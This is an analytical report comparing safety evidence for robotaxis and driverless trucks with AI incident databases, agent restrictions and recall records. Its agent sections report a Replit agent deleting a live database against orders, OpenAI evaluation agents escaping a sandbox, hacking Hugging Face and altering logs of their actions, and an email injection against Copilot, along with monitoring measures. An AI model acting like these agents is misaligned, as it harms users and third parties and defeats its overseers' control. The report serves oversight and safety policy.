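| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
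| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

Waymo's vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes, compared with the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

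Waymo takes its own crashes from its federal reports and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo then makes several choices to align the two:

- It raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
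- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.
- It counts vehicles in crashes on both sides. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

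*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research group IIHS, reports a similar overall result. It counts 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding incidents that people would not normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81% lower for injury crashes. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the overall reduction is roughly 59% to 75%.

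The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crashes, and Waymo's weighting by neighborhood may also contribute to the gap. We can't tell how much each difference explains.

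Insurance claims are another check, because they reflect who was liable. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. By the 3/n rule, having no injury claims over that distance is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. A later study over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

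### Objections and Waymo's answers

One objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic. The later Swiss Re study partly addresses the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

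Waymo's cars also have no driver to injure and sometimes carry no passengers, which must account for some of the reduction in injuries. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries did.

Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's local benchmark is a good way to test whether its cars do better on those streets, but it doesn't help predict how they would perform elsewhere. Neither side of the comparison includes much driving in snow, and Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure therefore does not support opening a freeway service.

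Weather may also bias the comparison within a city. Waymo suspended service during floods and storms in 2026, but the human benchmark includes people who kept driving. Waymo's benchmark can't adjust for time of day either, because the traffic data are annual averages.

Waymo's researchers produced the comparison, and the company has an interest in the result. But they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data. IIHS used its own method, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. IIHS president David Harkey called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

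The most serious objection to using Waymo's crash data for decisions about expansion is that it combines all software versions. Waymo correctly replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. But the next expansion will use the latest software, and a bad update could take a long time to show up in a record of 271 million miles. Waymo itself uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough beforehand, and uses the crash data only as a check afterward.

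### What a fleet average can hide

In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles, 2% of them on freeways. Its cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets but have three times as many injury crashes on freeways.

| Road type | Miles | Human drivers' expected crashes | Robotaxi crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 98 million | 392 | 69 |
| Freeways | 2 million | 2 | 6 |
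| Total | 100 million | 394 | 75 |

The fleet has 81% fewer crashes than human drivers, and the company might reasonably advertise that. If the company raises the freeway share of driving to 30% while keeping the total distance the same, the fleet's crash rate on each type of road doesn't change. But its freeway crashes rise from 6 to 90, while human drivers would have 30 over the same freeway distance. The fleet average still looks good, at 55% fewer crashes than human drivers.

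Separate figures for freeways would have revealed the problem before the expansion. If the cars were as safe as human drivers on freeways, the chance of six or more crashes there would be less than 2%. But someone has to choose the right category to examine. Separating freeways from streets would not reveal a fault that occurs only at closed lanes, like the one behind Waymo's freeway incursions in 2026.

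Waymo's results vary by type of crash. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now account for almost half of its injury crashes.

### Lesser events as an early warning

A company can't wait millions of miles after every software update to see whether crashes have increased. More frequent events can reveal a change much sooner. Suppose a fault doubles the rate of some event. Over a distance in which ten events would normally occur, the fleet will have about 20, a count that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time without the fault. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, that distance is about 15 million miles. For an event that normally happens once every 10,000 miles, such as a certain kind of hard braking, it is 100,000 miles.

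A count of hard-braking events, like a count of disengagements, is useful only if the events are linked to real danger. Braking for a child and braking for a shadow may be counted the same way. California's new reports on test vehicles at least require the location, the loss of speed and the type of object the system detected, rightly or wrongly, according to the California State Assembly briefing. With these details, a high count might lead an engineer to a junction where the cars keep braking unnecessarily.

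Targets for less serious events can also make a system less safe. The easiest way to reduce hard braking is to brake later or more gently, which may increase the risk of hitting something. A company that slows its cars down everywhere will probably have fewer hard stops, but other drivers may run into its cars from behind more often. Regulators would have to look at several measures together to notice such a trade-off.

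Minor crashes have some of the same problems. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. These collisions are frequent enough to count, but they may reflect tight parking and other people's carelessness more than the danger of a severe crash.

### Aurora's trucks, by day, by night and in rain

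Aurora, which develops automated trucks, widened the conditions in which they may operate in steps. It began daytime driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston on May 1, 2025. Later software releases added night driving, then runs to El Paso, then the wider Sun Belt, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*.

The law firm Husch Blackwell's alert *Autonomous trucking developments* reports that Aurora's three trucks had driven just over 20,000 driverless miles when night service began that summer. A clean record of that length rules out only rates above one event per 6,700 miles, and nearly all of those miles must have been in daylight, so Aurora needed other evidence to justify night service.

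Aurora's *The road never sleeps* credits simulation with letting the company test new abilities quickly, and says the company shows consistent performance on a small scale before expanding. It also promotes Aurora's lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects more than 450 meters away in the dark. Transport Topics' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Autonomous Truck Service* quotes Aurora's claim that the system identifies hazards up to 11 seconds sooner than a human driver. This is a large advantage, since a truck at 65 mph covers 450 meters in about 15 seconds. But sensor range doesn't show what the software does with the extra time. Aurora also cites the statistic that 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, which is a reason to want safer trucks at night but doesn't show that Aurora's trucks are safer.

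The company did not widen its operating conditions to include rain. In *Aurora’s autonomous trucks are now driving at night*, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said it had not finished validating the system for rain and was "not willing to put that check mark next to it". A truck that met sudden bad weather would pull off the road and wait for someone to rescue it.

Because of this caution, bad weather kept Aurora's fleet idle about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*. In February 2026, Aurora announced that its trucks could drive in rain, fog and heavy wind, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Aurora also announced that its trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a driver by January 2026, with no collisions attributed to its system.

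That record rules out rates above one attributable collision per 83,000 miles. An average American vehicle would have about a 44% chance of driving as far as the trucks did without any police-reported crash, including those caused by others. Because the trucks had waited out bad weather, the record included very little driving in the conditions Aurora was now adding. Most of the evidence about driving in rain must have come from simulation and supervised tests, but the company does not appear to have published the results or the standard its trucks had to meet.

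Aurora also used closed-track tests and a safety case for its next model of truck. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, it planned to complete both before hauling freight in these trucks without the observer that a partner had requested. Aurora planned to remove the observer in the second quarter of 2026. In July, AutoTechInsight's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes* reported the launch of the new model.

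Aurora does not appear to have reversed any of its expansions. It reduced its fleet in early 2026, from ten trucks in December, to check new routes and prepare for the new model. Urmson had hoped for "tens" of trucks by the end of 2025. The lack of a reversal is only mildly reassuring, because so few trucks have had little chance to encounter the rare situations that led Waymo to pull back.

### What California requires for a change

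Aurora made these decisions mostly in Texas, which had no permit rules for automated vehicles when night service began. In California, it would have needed an amended permit for each expansion. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires the test miles, the updated safety case, a $3,275 fee, and a certification that the company's tests show the vehicles are safe for public roads. The data supporting the safety case may come from road tests or simulation.

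For a heavy truck, up to 200,000 of the 250,000 test miles may come from other states, but 50,000 must be driverless miles in California. Only miles driven under a testing permit count, so a robotaxi company with tens of millions of commercial miles would still need 25,000 test miles to add a new type of road. This requirement is reasonable because the company could not have driven on that type of road commercially.

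Besides crashes, the safety case must cover functional safety, which is about what happens when a part fails, and safety of the intended function, which is about hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. It must also cover AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. For testing, the definition of a safety case in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* includes how the company tests for known dangerous situations, looks for unknown ones and investigates incidents.

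The California DMV asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case rather than submit all of it, because it decided that much of the evidence would be too long and technical. It can request more and consult outside experts. The law firm Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so there is no crash rate at which the department must approve or refuse an application.

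The industry complains that the rule covers too much. During the rulemaking, the Silicon Valley business group SVLG objected that even a new vehicle make or model would trigger the 250,000-mile requirement for trucks. Aurora's switch to a new truck in 2026 would have triggered it in California. Some new testing is reasonable because a different truck may have different brakes and blind spots, but much of what the software learned on the old truck should still apply.

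The requirement may be too weak for the newly added part of the domain. The test miles must be spread "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the rule sets no minimum for the new part. If a robotaxi company adding freeways drove 1,000 of its 25,000 test miles on them without an event, that would rule out only rates above one event every 333 miles.

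## AI incident databases and limits on software agents

Waymo and Aurora can support their expansions with mileage and crash counts. Nobody collects comparable data for most other AI systems. Researchers who want to know how often chatbots, hiring software or AI agents cause harm rely mainly on public databases of incidents that reached the news.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as a web browser or a database. Their operating conditions are the networks they can reach, the data they can read or change, and the tools they can use. A company can narrow this access after an incident, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways.

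### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors turn them into entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 1,460 incidents. By then the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors.

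Editors of the AI Incident Database accept an incident only if it is a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm, or nearly did. They classify a more general danger as an "issue". An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, editors will usually leave the event out. The rule makes sense for a record of harm, but it excludes most cases in which a safeguard worked.

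Later articles about the same event go into the existing entry, as do any lawsuits, investigations or recalls. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the investigation goes into the entry for that incident as a "response". Suspending a system or restricting access also counts as a response, so the database can record operating restrictions. A separate event may count as a "variant" if the same system caused similar harm for similar reasons.

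The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, leaves nearly all of this work to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
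2. Language models label each event an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible harm) or neither.
3. The models then label the individual articles, and the most common label decides how the monitor classifies the event.
4. Another model writes the summary and chooses the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

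Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AI incident monitor, based on news reports that the OECD does not verify. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This makes it poorly suited to tracking recalls, which often come weeks or months after the events that led to them.

### The Waymo freeway recall as an entry

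Waymo's June 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes began with a detailed federal filing from NHTSA. The press shortened it, as in Knutsson's headline "Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk". The table compares the filing with the OECD monitor's entry, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S*.

| Detail | Waymo's filing | OECD entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected | 3,871 driving systems | Nearly 4,000 robotaxis |
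| Events | One car on April 11, five on April 19, seven on May 18 | Multiple incidents in Arizona and California |
| Fault | The car did not recognize the closure, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards | The car did not recognize and avoid the closure |
| Operating restrictions | Two, with their dates and the committee that imposed them | Mentioned without dates or a decision-maker |
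| Harm | Greater potential for collisions | "Physical (injury)" |

The OECD's software works from news articles, so details can be lost when a journalist summarizes the filing or when the software summarizes the articles.

The missing dates are the most serious omission for anyone studying operating restrictions. Readers learn that there were restrictions, but not that seven cars entered closed lanes four weeks after the first restriction. The entry also omits one of the two faults, which was that cars could swerve into a closed lane to avoid a truck. An engineer at another company who read the entry might therefore check only whether its cars recognize cones.

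The injury label is misleading, because the filing reports no injuries or collisions. Under the OECD's own definitions, the event looks like a hazard rather than an incident. The software's stated reason for the label "incident" was that harm "or risk of harm" had occurred or was imminent, which blurs the two categories.

The monitor writes each summary when it adds the entry, so this one still describes the software fix as forthcoming, although Waymo finished installing it on June 29. An AIID entry would probably have preserved more information, since the AIID's rules give priority to a public recall report over a news story as the main evidence.

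### What the databases miss

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass through six stages to reach a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and tell others. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and decide that it fits their definitions. If half of the cases that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would end up in the database. The true shares are unknown and surely vary between kinds of harm.

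AI incident databases overrepresent large companies and English-language news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 AIID incidents and found that big technology companies had built or used the system in 35% of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. OpenAI's high count may reflect its large number of users and the attention it gets as much as the safety of its products.

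Incident databases can easily miss gradual harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases, and warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. None of the entries included a child's own account. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) identifies a similar gap for technical failures in which nobody dies. Most incidents with software agents are of this kind.

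Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, from the OECD's own team, found that reported incidents were increasing but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events, so the increase may only reflect more news about AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which the press loses interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention. Reports can also arrive months after the event, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so the latest figures are likely to be too low.

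An entry in the AI Incident Database may describe one person or summarize a warning about thousands, so the number of entries can differ greatly from the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

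For autonomous vehicles, the same researchers could use federal crash reports submitted under the Standing General Order instead of news stories. They counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimated that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The mileage is a rough estimate based partly on Waymo's share of the industry, for which the researchers averaged two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate somewhere from about 4.4 to 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. The looser federal reporting rules of June 2025 are also unlikely to explain the whole fall, since companies would have had to leave out about 740 crashes, more than the 517 they reported in the rest of that year. The rate probably fell, but by an uncertain amount.

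### Whether an entry has changed a system

There appears to be no documented case in which an entry in either database led a company or regulator to change the conditions in which a system may operate. The closest examples are changes that the AIID recorded after they were made. For instance, Richards and colleagues describe how Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The arrests and the lawsuit are enough to explain that change without the database.

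In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official responses from the responsible companies, but only 5.8% of new incidents had any response. Richards and colleagues later found that 97% of the 163 reports tagged as responses were not official company responses. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or others. The few official responses promised improvement without explaining what the company would do differently.

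The AI Incident Database's stated goal is to make similar incidents less likely, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Richards and colleagues accept that it "falls short in its original mission" of technical learning, but value it as a record of how society responds to failures. Atherton and McGregor, who maintain the guide, describe the database as a map of documented events and responses, and warn researchers against using its counts to compare safety.

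The OECD wants its AI incident monitor to provide evidence for policy and regulation. Any influence on policy or regulation would be hard to trace to a single entry, so the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that the databases have had none.

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the AIID, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry continually examines its own failures. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details and alerts the FAA or others who can correct an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway marking. People who report accidental violations get some protection from penalties.

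A contributor to the AI Incident Database (AIID), by contrast, usually knows about the incident only from an article. The AIID has no comparable way to send a warning to someone with the power and duty to act on it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for writing software. The agent deleted the application's live database after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin described the incident in a series of public posts.

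Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from those used by live applications. Replit also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss work without changing code.

Separating the databases is an operating restriction. The agent may make the same mistake again, but it should destroy test data instead of a customer's records. Lemkin's instruction was a much weaker limit, because it depended on the agent obeying it. A limit that appears only in a car's owner's manual has the same weakness. Backups don't prevent a deletion, but they can make it much less harmful.

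One customer's account prompted these changes, without any figure for how often Replit's agents deleted data. Lemkin could check the conversation and the damage, and other customers could test whether an agent still had access to their live data. Only Replit could examine all its customers' records and count similar failures.

News stories rarely contain the evidence an investigator would need to explain an AI agent's failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists that evidence as logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. In one example, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders could not fully judge the fix because they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the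 user's or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

### OpenAI cuts its agents off from the internet

A year after the Replit incident, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

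Accounts differ on who noticed the attack first. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not know what had happened until the attack was over. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The difference matters because a company that learns of an escape from the victim can't rely on its own monitoring to know when to stop.

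OpenAI restricted its models several times over the following months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the July and August measures, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach |
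| Announced August 18 | Two-week pause in some training of its latest models; the largest planned run stays on hold | The breach, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | A research model gains limited internet access |
| After the pause | Frontier training runs without live internet access | The same event |

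In July, OpenAI restricted a whole class of activity first and worked out the details later, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. OpenAI then allowed individual research tasks to resume as they met new security requirements. The August pause was also a response to what a new model might be able to do, a cause with no close equivalent in the vehicle cases.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. Automated systems now examine the models' internal activity, reasoning and use of tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it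 covers.

One weakness is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Unwanted internet access happened again in September, within about a month of the August announcement. The August measures had not yet solved the problem, but OpenAI had only started to put its new network controls in place, so the September event doesn't show that the finished controls failed. After the second pause, OpenAI added a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

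As with Waymo's flood restriction, a clean record without live internet access will be little evidence of how a model behaves online, and customers will want agents that can go online. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. These reviews are the closest equivalent to California's permit stages, but OpenAI conducts them itself.

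An agent can also try to get around its limits, whereas a robotaxi doesn't search for ways to leave its mapped area. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that about 700 agents took part in the July attack and that some of OpenAI's models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. A company therefore has to keep such records where its agents can't change them.

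Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access during testing. Those models gained unauthorized access without technically escaping their test environment.

### Who could check OpenAI's account

OpenAI held most of the evidence. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face could examine the intrusion into its own systems, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review.

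The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published the most detailed outside check, a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. They could therefore test OpenAI's account of how the agents had worked together, but not whether the August restrictions were adequate.

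In an account of redeploying a model internally, OpenAI describes testing new monitoring safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had earlier taken actions it shouldn't have. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Like Cruise's software check after its left-turn crash, this test covers only known failures.

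OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training, unlike Waymo, which needs the DMV's agreement to return to California's freeways. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with a federal review process in August, but that it was voluntary and the government had not published its details.

### What the reporting laws allow

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require some companies to report incidents. The table's information on who must report what comes from Mengesha and colleagues, its European deadlines from *Scheming in the wild*, and its American deadlines from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

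| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | In stages |
| Who reports | A few developers of the most advanced models | A few developers of the most advanced models | Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they report | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | "Serious incidents" |
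| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Duty to publish the reports | None | None | None |
| Can a report lead an authority to restrict the system? | No permit to restrict | No permit to restrict | Yes, for systems on the market |

The state laws mainly give officials information. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but a fine doesn't remove an agent's network access. A report might prompt an investigation or a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's safeguards had been inadequate. A court case is a much slower way to change the conditions in which a system may operate than an order like the DMV's to Waymo.

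Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that presents a risk. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine providers that don't comply. These powers are the closest equivalent to restricting a robotaxi permit. But according to The National Law Review, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so reports about those systems may take a while to have any effect.

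The EU's powers also fit the OpenAI incident poorly, because they mainly concern products on the market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the California and EU laws, covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A model that escapes its test environment seems to fit that exception. Even so, an authority would probably receive the report after the company had decided what to restrict.

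The Replit deletion would probably fall outside all three laws. Replit was not developing one of the most advanced models, a tool for writing software is not normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, and the loss of one customer's database is far from a catastrophe. Agents with access to ordinary business data could cause many failures of this size without any company having to report them.

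## What the recalls and restrictions changed, compared

A company can keep many failures of its AI agents private, but it must report any safety defect it finds in a driverless car to NHTSA, which publishes the report. From March 2022 to November 2026, four companies recalled driverless systems at least 17 times. Their recall reports usually give the dates of the first incident, the response and the remedy, so we can compare cases that otherwise have little in common.

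### The 17 recalls

In the table, the delay runs from the first incident in the recall report to the first change in the cars' software or in where they could drive. "Both" means a software change and an operating restriction. A problem counts as recurring if similar incidents followed the first change, even if they had a different cause.

| Recall | What happened | Who noticed first | Remedy | Delay in days | Did it recur? |
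|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, March 2022 | System shut down and the car hit a sign | Pony.ai | Software | 1 | Not known to |
| Cruise, August 2022 | Crash during a left turn | Cruise | Both | 33 at most | Not known to |
| Cruise, November 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | Cruise | Both | 22 | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Waymo | Software | 9 | Not known to |
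| Waymo, June 2024 | Car hit a utility pole | Waymo | Software and maps | 8 | Not known to |
| Cruise, August 2024 | Unexpected hard braking | NHTSA, from crash reports | Software | Unclear | Driverless service never resumed |
| Zoox, March 2025 | Unexpected hard braking | NHTSA, from crash reports | Software | At least 179 | Not known to |
| Zoox, May 1, 2025 | Collision with a car | Zoox | Both | 0 | Not known to |
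| Waymo, May 2025 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and the like | Waymo, by its own account | Software | 704 at most | Not known to, once all cars had the update |
| Zoox, May 22, 2025 | Car moved off beside a fallen scooter rider | Zoox | Both | 0 | Not known to |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Waymo | Software | 44 | Yes |
| Zoox, December 2025 | 62 unnecessary lane crossings | Zoox | Software | 73 | The first update was only a partial fix |
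| Waymo, May 2026 | Car drove into floodwater | Waymo | Restriction | 0 | Yes |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Both | 9 | Yes |
| Zoox, July 2026 | Car entered a smoky fire scene | Zoox | Both | At least 17 | Not known to |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes again | Unclear | Restriction | 36 at most | Yes |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Car stopped obeying an officer's hand signals | Unclear | Software | Unclear | Too early to tell |
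| *For comparison:* Tesla, December 2023 | Drivers misused Level 2 Autosteer | NHTSA | Software | Unclear | Still under investigation |

The list leaves out a recall that Cruise issued in spring 2023 after one of its cars ran into the back of a bus. The counts below also exclude Tesla, because its drivers have to supervise the driving.

Nine of the 17 recalls changed only software or maps, six combined a software change with a restriction, and two still rely on a restriction alone. None of Waymo's four recalls in 2024 and 2025 involved a restriction, but three of its four in 2026 did.

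The problem recurred in four cases, all Waymo's. Nine others have no known recurrence, and Zoox needed a second update for its lane crossings. The remaining three are impossible to judge because Cruise never resumed driverless service and Waymo's hand-signal recall is too recent.

In the cases with exact dates, the median delay was about nine days. All three same-day responses were restrictions, since a company can stop its cars without knowing what went wrong.

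The delays depend on when a company's account starts, though. Waymo's delay for floods is zero because its recall report begins on April 20, 2026, the day it restricted its fleet. By then, floodwater had trapped other Waymo cars in San Antonio and Phoenix.

### Pony.ai and Waymo's early recalls

Shepardson reported that Pony.ai's recall was the first of an automated driving system. The company corrected its rounding error on the evening of the crash in October 2021 and installed the new code on all three cars by the next day. It filed a recall only after NHTSA asked for one almost four months later, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

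California's permit decisions, not the recall, changed where Pony.ai could drive. Shepardson reports that the state suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, more than a month after the fix. Pony.ai later regained permission to test with a safety driver. It lost that permission again, apparently over its test drivers' safety violations, and then got it back. It has since left California and operates in China, according to the California State Assembly briefing.

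Waymo's first recall followed two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and another Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) calls such an arrangement exceptionally rare, but the second car still repeated the first one's mistake. Waymo's cars later repeated one another's mistake at closed freeway lanes too.

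In May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes such collisions to a combination of conditions, including the low "damage score" the software gave the pole and the lack of a hard edge on the map between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo corrected the software and the maps within 16 days. Adding hard edges to a map slightly reduces the space where a car may drive, so a software remedy can also be a restriction.

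Waymo took much longer to fix the problem with gates. Between December 2022 and December 2024, its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company was already working on the problem when NHTSA began investigating. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024), which opened that investigation in May 2024, lists 22 incidents of various kinds, including 17 crashes. Waymo began installing the final update in November 2024, and the last known collision with a barrier happened during the rollout. We don't know whether that car already had the new software.

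### Zoox's two pauses and three other recalls

Zoox's first recall covered cars that braked hard without good reason, for instance when a motorcyclist approached fast from behind, according to *Recall 25E019000*. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024, and its *PE24015 Close Resume* records that the agency closed the investigation because of the recall. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) traces the recall to two incidents.

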